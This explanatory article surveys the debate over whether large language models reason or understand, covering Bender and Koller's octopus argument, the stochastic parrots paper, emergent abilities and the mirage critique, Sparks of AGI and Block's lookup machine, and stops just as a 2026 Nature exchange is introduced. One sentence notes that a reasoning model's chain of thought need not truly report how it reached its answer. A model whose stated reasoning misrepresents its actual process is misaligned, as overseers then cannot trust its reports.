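# Why researchers disagree about whether AI systems reason

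## What do researchers disagree about when they disagree over whether an AI reasons?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write out explanations of their solutions. Some researchers take this behaviour as a sign of reasoning or understanding (the crediting reading). Others attribute it to recall of training text, accidental clues in the tests or imitation, and see no need to credit the model with anything more (the deflationary reading). The two camps mostly accept the same facts about what the models produce, but disagree about what to conclude from them.

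On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, and the magazine IEEE Spectrum hosted a debate between two researchers over whether LLMs understand. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argued that they do not, and Sébastien Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, argued that they do. Two of the slogans in the wider dispute come from papers they co-wrote, "stochastic parrots" from Bender's and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" from Bubeck's.

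According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender's case starts from how LLMs are trained. People using language draw on the situation and the speaker's cues as well as the words, but an LLM's training supplies only the form of the words, without the use anyone was making of them. On her account, a chatbot's reply makes sense because the person reading it makes sense of it. She called understanding in an LLM an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and added that the data needed to verify it must not be hidden. Someone who cannot search the training data will struggle to tell whether a model worked out an answer or whether the answer was already in that data. She also said that producing text in response to text, which may look like reasoning, really tests how closely the system models its training data.

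Bubeck opened by saying that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He pointed to rapid progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and said that within a couple of years models had gone from high-school mathematics to working on problems that no human can solve alone. But he thought that only a person who interacts with a system, and probes how deep it can go, can judge whether it understands. He also suggested asking instead whether the chatbot had helped *you* to understand more. He ended by calling LLMs both parrot and spark, and described understanding as a continuum on which the balance is shifting.

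Bubeck and Bender agreed that a benchmark score does not establish understanding, but disagreed about what would. Bubeck's method, a long probing conversation, has a known weakness. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see understanding in a machine at the faintest hint of humanlike language. The effect is named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that fooled people anyway, and one would expect it to occur in a long conversation. Bender's standard is less likely to be met by mistake, but it may be impossible to meet. If training on the form of words cannot yield understanding, then no reply in words could count as the extraordinary evidence Bender requires, however open the data.

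### How an LLM comes to answer questions

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Mitchell and Krakauer put the count at billions to trillions. Developers feed the network stretches of text with a piece missing, usually the next word or fragment of a word. The network assigns a probability to every candidate, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the correct one. Developers repeat this over terabytes of web pages and books. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result as a very large statistical record of which words and phrases tend to go together in the training text. Further training makes the network better at following a user's instructions.

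At the prediction stage, a network learns whatever helps it predict text, and researchers disagree partly over what that includes. Nobody sets out to teach it logic or arithmetic at this stage, but a system that can add can more easily continue a passage that breaks off at "so the total comes to".

A reasoning model is an LLM that has had another round of training. Developers give it problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, let it write intermediate text before it answers, and reward it mostly for getting the final answer right. The intermediate text is called its chain of thought. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's description of its o1 reasoning models, which "think before they answer". With that description, OpenAI already takes a side on whether the models reason. Because the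 reward depends mainly on the answer, the chain of thought need not be a true report of how the model got there, and researchers separately disagree about how far to trust it.

Benchmarks let researchers score different models on the same questions. Two of the older ones, GLUE and SuperGLUE, include tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. By early 2023, Google's PaLM model often equalled or beat people on these. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that names like "general language understanding" and "commonsense reasoning" rest on the assumption that a good score requires humanlike understanding, which is what researchers dispute. Scores have since risen much further. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey chapter, describes benchmarks that models exhausted sooner than anyone expected, and a gold-medal-level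 performance on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The chapter still calls what such performance reveals about the models' cognitive nature "highly disputed", which suggests that better scores can't settle the argument.

### Four claims in one word

One reason it has not is that "the model reasons" can mean at least four things:

- The model gives right answers.
- It gives right answers to unfamiliar problems, unlike those in its training data.
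- It reaches its answers by a process that deserves the name reasoning.
- It grasps what its words mean.

An LLM might be given this primary-school arithmetic problem: "Eggs come in boxes of six. Maria buys four boxes and breaks three eggs on the way home. How many unbroken eggs does she have?" If it writes 21, the answer is right, and neither camp has any reason to deny it.

It is little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar problems, though, because the web is full of similar questions and may well contain this one. Suppose the numbers are changed to 43 boxes of 17 eggs, with 58 eggs broken. If the model now answers 673, it is unlikely to have copied the answer. A sceptic can still object that only the numbers are new, since "multiply, then subtract" is one of the most common methods in school mathematics. Researchers have to judge how different a problem must be to count as unfamiliar,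 and outsiders can hardly check that judgement when the developer keeps the training data private.

Researchers also disagree about the process that produced the answer. The model may have multiplied and subtracted in some internal form, or it may have matched the wording to a template (boxes, buys, breaks) and filled in the slots. Which of these happened inside the network is a factual question, but people also differ over whether the word "reasoning" covers filling in a template, which is how many schoolchildren get through word problems. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, treats the factual question as open: LLM reasoning may follow a logical structure that people could interpret, or it may emerge from statistical patterns learned in training.

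The remaining question is whether the LLM understands words such as "egg" and "breaks". A pocket calculator gives 673 for 17 × 43 − 58, and it can handle numbers that nobody has entered before by following a strict procedure, but no one thinks it knows what an egg is. A person can therefore consistently accept that the LLM gets right answers, succeeds with new numbers and even uses a respectable process, while denying that it understands those words. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this position with the word "tickle", which an LLM can use although it has never felt a tickle. On this view, understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation, not to another word. Conversely, a seven-year-old who has dropped a box of eggs knows exactly what the question is about but may well get 17 × 43 wrong.

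Unlike a calculator, an LLM had to turn Maria's shopping into a sum and work out that the broken eggs should be subtracted, not added. Someone who credits the LLM with reasoning will say that doing this reliably, however the question is worded, is a large part of knowing about eggs. Mitchell and Krakauer cite researchers with a similar view, who hold that meaning arises from a concept's role among other concepts and that LLMs probably capture important parts of it. The answer 673 does little to confirm or refute that theory of meaning.

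In the Computer History Museum debate, Bender and Bubeck mostly addressed different claims, so both could be right. Bender's main argument is about meaning, though her demand for open data also bears on whether the problems were really unfamiliar. Bubeck's evidence is that AI systems progressed from school mathematics to research problems, which bears on whether they get right answers and can solve unfamiliar problems. For the other claims, he relied on probing. As the museum reports them, neither argument has much to do with the process between problem and answer.

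David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute, drew a similar distinction in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), which discussed OpenAI's leading model at the time. He answered "yes and no". GPT-4 could understand in the sense of coordinating, as two people do when one asks for a spoon and the other hands it over. Constructive understanding requires more, as when a student learns some calculus and then uses it on a problem the teacher has not yet mentioned. Krakauer thought GPT-4 probably lacked this.

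Krakauer's answer has held up only in part. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so by the calculus example a gold-medal score looks like constructive understanding, at least within mathematics. But Krakauer also said that a person who hears about a trolley rolling towards a cat forms a small physical model of the scene and asks about friction and wheels, whereas GPT-4 uses no such model. An olympiad score cannot refute that claim, because the claim is about how a system produces its answer.

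One question that Mitchell and Krakauer list is whether talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error that confuses links among words with links between words and experience. The researchers who think it is have a reason to set aside every benchmark result, past or future. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether statistical correlations on a vast scale could produce abilities that work just as well as human understanding. Those who expect the answer to be yes will care a great deal about performance.

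### How divided researchers are

The best-known figure on this split comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. It was conducted in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The survey's percentages cover only the 327 respondents who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of the people who met that condition. Mitchell and Krakauer give the sample as 480, which counts everyone who completed the survey.

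The statement was about what some model *could* do, not what any model of 2022 did. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. The even split may therefore reflect different expectations of the technology or different uses of the word, and we cannot tell which from the split alone. On a neighbouring item, agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other non-text data, which suggests that many doubters wanted words tied to something outside text. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some respondents must have believed both that a text-trained model could understand and that no written test could show it.

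The nearly even split also partly reflects who replied. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but about 35% of the membership of the field's professional association. A more representative sample might well have leaned towards no.

No later survey of researchers appears to have included the same statement. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists five recent polls of the NLP community, with between 135 and 327 respondents, and the 2022 survey is the largest of them. A 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence got more press. TechSpot reported that 76% of 475 researchers thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone could agree and still believe that today's models reason, because the question was about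 a route to human-level systems.

The survey closest to an update is by Højer and colleagues, who questioned 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. Asked to pick from a list the abilities these systems lack, 59% picked reasoning and 36% picked understanding. Højer and colleagues found the figure for understanding surprisingly low and read it as a change since 2022.

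That reading is shaky because respondents ticked the abilities they thought were missing, and leaving a box blank doesn't mean they thought the ability was present. For example, 47% didn't tick embodiment, though a chatbot has no body. The 36% is better read as the share willing to deny understanding outright. It is still odd that more people denied reasoning than understanding, since grasping meaning seems more demanding. The wording may explain this, because the questionnaire defined reasoning as logical inference but let respondents decide what understanding meant.

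About 77% of senior researchers rejected the description "intelligent", while about 56% of students accepted it. Respondents whose goal was to build intelligent technology were more likely to think it already existed, though the survey cannot show whether the goal influenced the belief or the reverse. All of these answers predate the olympiad result, and opinions may have changed since. When Højer and colleagues asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% said that no adequate test exists.

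## Where did "stochastic parrot" and "emergent reasoning" come from?

The argument behind "stochastic parrot" is a year older than the phrase. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, made it in the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Researchers had begun to write that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, understood text. Bender and Koller thought these researchers were confusing two parts of language.

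### An octopus on an undersea cable

Bender and Koller distinguish form, the observable part of language, such as ink, sounds or the characters in a file, from meaning, the relation between a form and something outside language. They focus on the speaker's communicative intent, so they treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what someone could use it to communicate. For example, a guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to shut a window. The host works out i from e, partly by noticing the draught. A collection of text contains only the e of each pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn the pairing, even in principle.

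They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

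O handles small talk well because it has heard plenty of it. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but it has noticed how B replies to similar news. Some general praise may satisfy A, because A will read meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do with them. O has never heard an exchange like this, and it cannot work out an answer because it cannot connect "bear" or "sticks" to anything. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test at this point (a machine passes the test by convincing a person that it is human).

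The story claims that O does not understand the messages and predicts that its ignorance will sooner or later show. On Bender and Koller's definitions, the claim would remain true even if O's advice about the bear were excellent. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a paper on teaching the argument, summarises the prediction as saying that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. But whether they would depends on what people have sent over the cable. Two islanders may never have mentioned bears, whereas the web has plenty of advice on bear attacks, and later models did exceed some predictions in the 2020 paper. The bear is also an awkward test of meaning alone, since Bender and Koller say that the task also takes reasoning and creative problem-solving.

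Critics have mostly disputed the claim about understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some notion of what communication is, but this objection applies more to the story than to the argument. The paper makes a better point when it argues that "understanding" has several meanings, and that text is obviously enough for learning how language is structured but not for learning to act in the world. Bender and Koller had already chosen a definition, though, so this reply amounts to rejecting their choice.

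*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence instead. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a vision model does the same for images. A fairly simple mathematical transformation can closely align the two sets of numbers, even though neither model had access to the other's data. The paper infers that statistical patterns in text have some implicit connection to the world. If so, O could learn more from the cable than the story allows. But O would not know which of the patterns it had learned stood for coconuts, and researchers usually fit such a transformation using matched words and images, which O doesn't have.

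Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that also tied the text to something else. People on both sides tend to forget this limit. Leading models now train on images as well as text, and reasoning models also get rewards for right answers, so the 2020 argument does not apply to them as it stands. Anyone who wants to extend it to these models has to show that images and rewards still don't provide what a system needs to learn meaning.

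### What the parrot paper claimed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made this account of meaning part of a wider case against building ever-larger models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. Mitchell signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", but Bender (2022) gives her real name in slides for a talk. Margaret Mitchell is not the Melanie Mitchell who writes with Krakauer. The fourth author, Angelina McMillan-Major, was at the University of Washington.

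The phrase "stochastic parrot" ends a passage on why machine text seems coherent to us. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance, as when a model picks each next word from a weighted list.

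Bender and colleagues support their claim that no understanding takes place in any language model partly with the argument from form and partly with experiments. Other researchers had removed accidental clues from language-understanding tests and shown that models had been relying on them. These experiments are good evidence about those models on those tests, but the claim about all language models has to rest on the argument from form.

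They also say that no intention to communicate lies behind a language model's text, and that the text doesn't draw on any internal picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Their reason is that nothing in the training data involved telling another person what one thinks, and that a machine is unable to do this. This is a fair reason to deny communicative intent. But whether a network builds some internal model of what its training text describes is a question for experiments, and a system could have such a model without intending to tell anyone anything.

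Most of the paper is about other things, including the emissions and expense of developing large models. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that developing one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. By the same estimates, raising a standard English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points took an extra $150,000 of computing. They add that people harmed by the resulting climate change often get nothing from the models, since few developers build large ones for languages such as Dhivehi, which is spoken in the Maldives.

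"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models pick up biases from the web text they are trained on. Younger people and people in rich countries are overrepresented in that text, so models pick up their views. The text also contains a lot of racism and misogyny. Larger datasets make the problem worse, because nobody can document that much text after collecting it. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a project can afford to document.

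They then turn to harms from using the models. A model may repeat slurs and stereotypes, and extremists could use one to fill a message board with fake sympathisers. In a case that had already happened, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Much of the paper would hold even if its argument about meaning were wrong. Training a model that understood every word would emit just as much carbon dioxide, and the model could still learn prejudice from prejudiced text. Bender and colleagues note that the risk of people extracting private information from a model doesn't depend on how coherent its text seems. Their worry about misplaced trust is more closely linked to meaning, since they think readers wrongly assume that someone means what the text says. But the lack of anyone accountable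 for the text is a problem whether or not the model understands it. Rejecting the label "stochastic parrot" therefore answers only a small part of the paper, and a reader can do so while accepting its warnings about data, expense and emissions.

*Stochastic Parrots*, by Sánchez García and Gasser, recounts that the four authors submitted the paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Google objected to it, and Gebru and Mitchell had left the company by the end of February 2021 (Google said Gebru had resigned, while she said it had fired her). The dispute made the paper famous well outside the field. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

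By then many people used "stochastic parrot" to mean that chatbots only repeat what they have read. The original claim is compatible with a model that writes new sentences, because stitching old pieces together in new ways produces new text. The popular version is easier to test, since one good answer to a truly new problem counts against it, but such an answer doesn't affect the 2021 claim about meaning. Bender and colleagues are partly to blame for the confusion, because parrots are known for repeating things and "haphazardly" suggests that the results will be poor.

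### Abilities that appear with size

"Emergent reasoning" has no single source, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, made the word "emergent" popular. Later papers have cited it more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept from physics to computer science. Wei, Tay and colleagues took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They said nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

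In practice, "present" meant scoring clearly better than chance. Wei and colleagues mainly looked at few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few solved examples before a question and the model continues the pattern without further training. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a typical case: on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

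One of the examples shows why people found this exciting. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size, on Word in Context, the SuperGLUE task of comparing a word's meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM then overcame this limitation, scoring above chance with the same general design and about three times as many parameters.

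Reasoning became part of the discussion of emergence through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues reported that showing the steps helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and they listed "multi-step reasoning" among the emergent abilities. The definition of emergence was still based on test scores, not on how a model got its answers, so a model that had memorised more sums could qualify as well as one that had learned to add.

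The thresholds also varied between models. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason and expected later research to bring many abilities to smaller models.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a general explanation of apparently sudden gains based on that warning.

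Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time), and the test gives a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the mark with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
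| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.98, the score goes from 11% to 35% to 82%. At 0.50, the model gets half its tokens right but would score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think this model couldn't do the task at all and that the ability appeared later. The last column counts wrong tokens instead, and that number falls steadily as p rises.

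Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size using earlier measurements showing that a model's average prediction error on each token falls smoothly as models grow. In their illustration, the error of a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the error shrinks as N increases. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting a k-token answer entirely right is roughly that number to the power k. This probability rises smoothly with N, but for long answers its curve appears to jump.

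The addition scores fit this quite well. If a sum has three digits and each digit is a separate token, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The progress no longer looks sudden, though this is only a rough illustration because GPT-3 doesn't write numbers one digit at a time.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also reviewed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring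 rules. One required an exact match with the right answer. The other gave credit only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

The second rule can produce a jump even when the answer is a single choice. With two options, a model that raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore Google's LaMDA models on tasks where the models had seemed to show emergent abilities, and the jumps disappeared.

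This convincingly explains many of the jumps. It is much less informative about reasoning, because it doesn't explain why p rises. Either memorising more sums or learning to carry digits would raise p. A smooth curve isn't evidence for memorisation over reasoning, since children learning to multiply also improve gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, although their results were close to what it predicts.

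The strict score can also be the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Someone who needs correct totals will see a useless tool become useful over a fairly short range of model sizes. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but climbs steadily under a finer one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how one interprets the word "present".

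Some thresholds also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) followed models through training and plotted their scores against prediction error on the training text rather than against model size. On two multiple-choice tests, performance began to improve only once that error fell below a certain level, and the same threshold appeared with the Brier score. The improvement looks more like a bend in the curve than a sudden jump.

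*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small addition models repeatedly from different random starting points and tested them on longer sums. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into two clusters rather than spreading evenly between failure and success. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which is close to an explanation Wei and colleagues had suggested for multi-step reasoning. Both results come from artificial tasks, so they show that real thresholds can exist, but not that GPT-3's addition involved one.

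The abstract of the 2023 paper says only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Schaeffer was blunter when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The cautious version has held up better. Textbooks now tend to teach the claim of emergence together with the objection to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does.

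Lu and colleagues challenged the claim on different grounds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as attributing the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. This bears more directly on reasoning than the shape of a curve does, because it concerns what the model is doing. But it won't persuade everyone, since many people would call it intelligent when a person picks up a new task from a few examples.

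### Sparks

Other researchers called an ability emergent because nobody had trained the model for it. Webb, Holyoak and Lu used the word in roughly this way in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), whose title is about as close as the literature comes to the phrase "emergent reasoning". The boldest claim of this type came in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

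They had been working with an early, text-only version of GPT-4. Standard benchmarks seemed of little use to them, because they didn't know the full details of the training data and had to assume it included every existing test, so they made up unusual tasks. They asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and rest the laptop on top of them. They also used a modern version of a psychologists' test, in which one person moves a file in a shared folder without telling another. GPT-4 correctly predicted where the other person would look for it.

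In the best-known demonstration, GPT-4 drew a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing was crude but recognisable. Since the training data might have contained something similar, Bubeck and colleagues altered the code, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 put the horn on the head. This is better evidence than the drawing, because the model had to identify which shape in the altered code was the head.

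Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence, because these abilities were so broad and many came close to human level. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning ahead and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. They also wrote that the only real test of understanding might be whether a system can produce new knowledge, such as new theorems, which LLMs could not do at the time.

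The measurement objection mostly doesn't apply to this paper, which relied on striking examples rather than curves. The main problem was that outsiders couldn't check them. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so they couldn't search it for rhyming proofs or stacking puzzles. They also couldn't rerun the tests on the same system, because the public got a later version with more safety training. Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorns got worse as that training went on, so a researcher who got a bad unicorn from the public model couldn't tell whether the original result had been a fluke or the model had changed. The team had also chosen which examples to present, and readers can't tell from selected successes how often GPT-4 would succeed on similar tasks.

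The demonstrations may still be accurate, but readers have to rely on the judgement of a few people at a company that had invested heavily in OpenAI. Krakauer and colleagues make the same complaint about claims of emergence in general, and add that the mechanisms inside the models are usually unknown as well.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also think that most of this literature misuses the word "emergence". In physics, emergence involves a new and simpler description of a system. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A half-written program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call that improvement emergent. Training adjusts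 every part of an LLM to fit an enormous amount of human text, so it may in effect program in the LLM's abilities.

Krakauer and colleagues would therefore want evidence from inside the network that it had formed compact concepts and was using them. Their example of a promising case is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. If that holds for larger models, it counts against the parrot paper's remark about lacking any model of the world. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

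Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a real emergent capability would not amount to emergent intelligence. A calculator has many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it cannot detect that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. People do this routinely. Physicists, for example, applied the inverse-square law, under which doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter, to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". They suspect that LLMs instead do "more with more", adding one capability after another using large amounts of data and energy.

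They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between arbitrary symbols. Both could learn them through long trial and error, which produced a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. People could reach the same pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change from a verbal explanation in an LLM. A defender of LLMs could reply that a model following a new instruction in its prompt also changes its internal activity in response to a sentence, without further training. But to meet their standard, researchers would have to show that the instruction produced the same kind of reorganisation inside the model, which a correct answer alone can't show.

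The emphasis on economy is more open to dispute. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a response to Krakauer and colleagues, is subtitled "AGI as an Archipelago of Experts", which sounds much like the collection of calculators that Krakauer and colleagues dismiss. Human experts aren't always economical either. Chess masters rely on thousands of familiar patterns built up over years of play, and few people would say they don't understand chess as a result. Krakauer and colleagues give no figure for how compact a solution must be to count as intelligent, so two researchers could agree on everything that happens inside a model and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

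## Why can the same behaviour support opposite conclusions?

Researchers who disagree about whether an LLM reasons usually have little evidence besides its output. Very different processes can produce the same output, so anyone who concludes from a right answer that a model reasons needs grounds for ruling out processes that don't involve reasoning. Philosophers considered the extreme case of this problem decades before LLMs existed.

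### A machine that looks up its replies

The Turing test encouraged the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold up its end of any conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to refute that idea, starting with the strongest form of it he could find. This version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The machine must be able to reply sensibly even to remarks that nobody happens to make, and fooling a gullible judge isn't enough.

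Block then described a machine that meets this standard. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. An imaginary team of programmers goes through all of them and stores on tape the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and it produces every later reply by the same lookup alone.

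Suppose someone asks Block's machine how many unbroken eggs Maria has if she starts with 43 boxes of 17 and 58 eggs are broken. The machine types 673, because a programmer worked out the answer in advance. It can also explain the method, because a programmer wrote that explanation too. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it produces its replies, and not only on whether they are sensible.

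Block was arguing against a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute, so he could admit that his machine might be physically impossible. He took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But because the machine only has to be conceivable, it is no evidence that any system people can build works by looking up its replies.

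Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) that any real system able to pass a demanding Turing test must do something more interesting than look up stored answers. His example is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, compared with at least 4 to 15 terabytes of training text. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't contain a full copy, let alone a table of every possible conversation. But Gilestro cautions that a model can still memorise particular test questions, and that a file-compression program also exploits patterns in text without comprehending any of it.

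Hardly anyone who doubts that LLMs reason thinks they are Block's machine, though. Sceptics usually have in mind something between that machine and a system that reasons, such as one that stores many fragments and templates and is good at adapting them. Block also thought something like this was possible. Real people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks like those of the 1960s chatbot that gave the Eliza effect its name. The size of the full table rules out pure lookup, but not a mixture of this kind.

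Block's argument does not disqualify a system just for working differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but who turn out to process information very differently from us. He says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". He does think some processes are too poor to count as intelligent, including lookup. He admits he can say little about what the richer ones have in common, though he suggests it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. His argument therefore counts the Martians as intelligent and the lookup machine as unintelligent, but leaves open where an LLM falls between them.

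Some philosophers reject even Block's toaster verdict, or at least his reason for it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, someone who knew what to look for could tell from the conversation alone. Block considered one obvious giveaway, that a machine with old tapes could not discuss this week's news, but replied that a castaway who had missed the last 25 years couldn't either.

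### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in a *Nature* Comment that AI already has human-level intelligence and that "the evidence is clear" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Their claim was about general intelligence, which covers more than reasoning, but people who credit LLMs with reasoning often argue in the same way.

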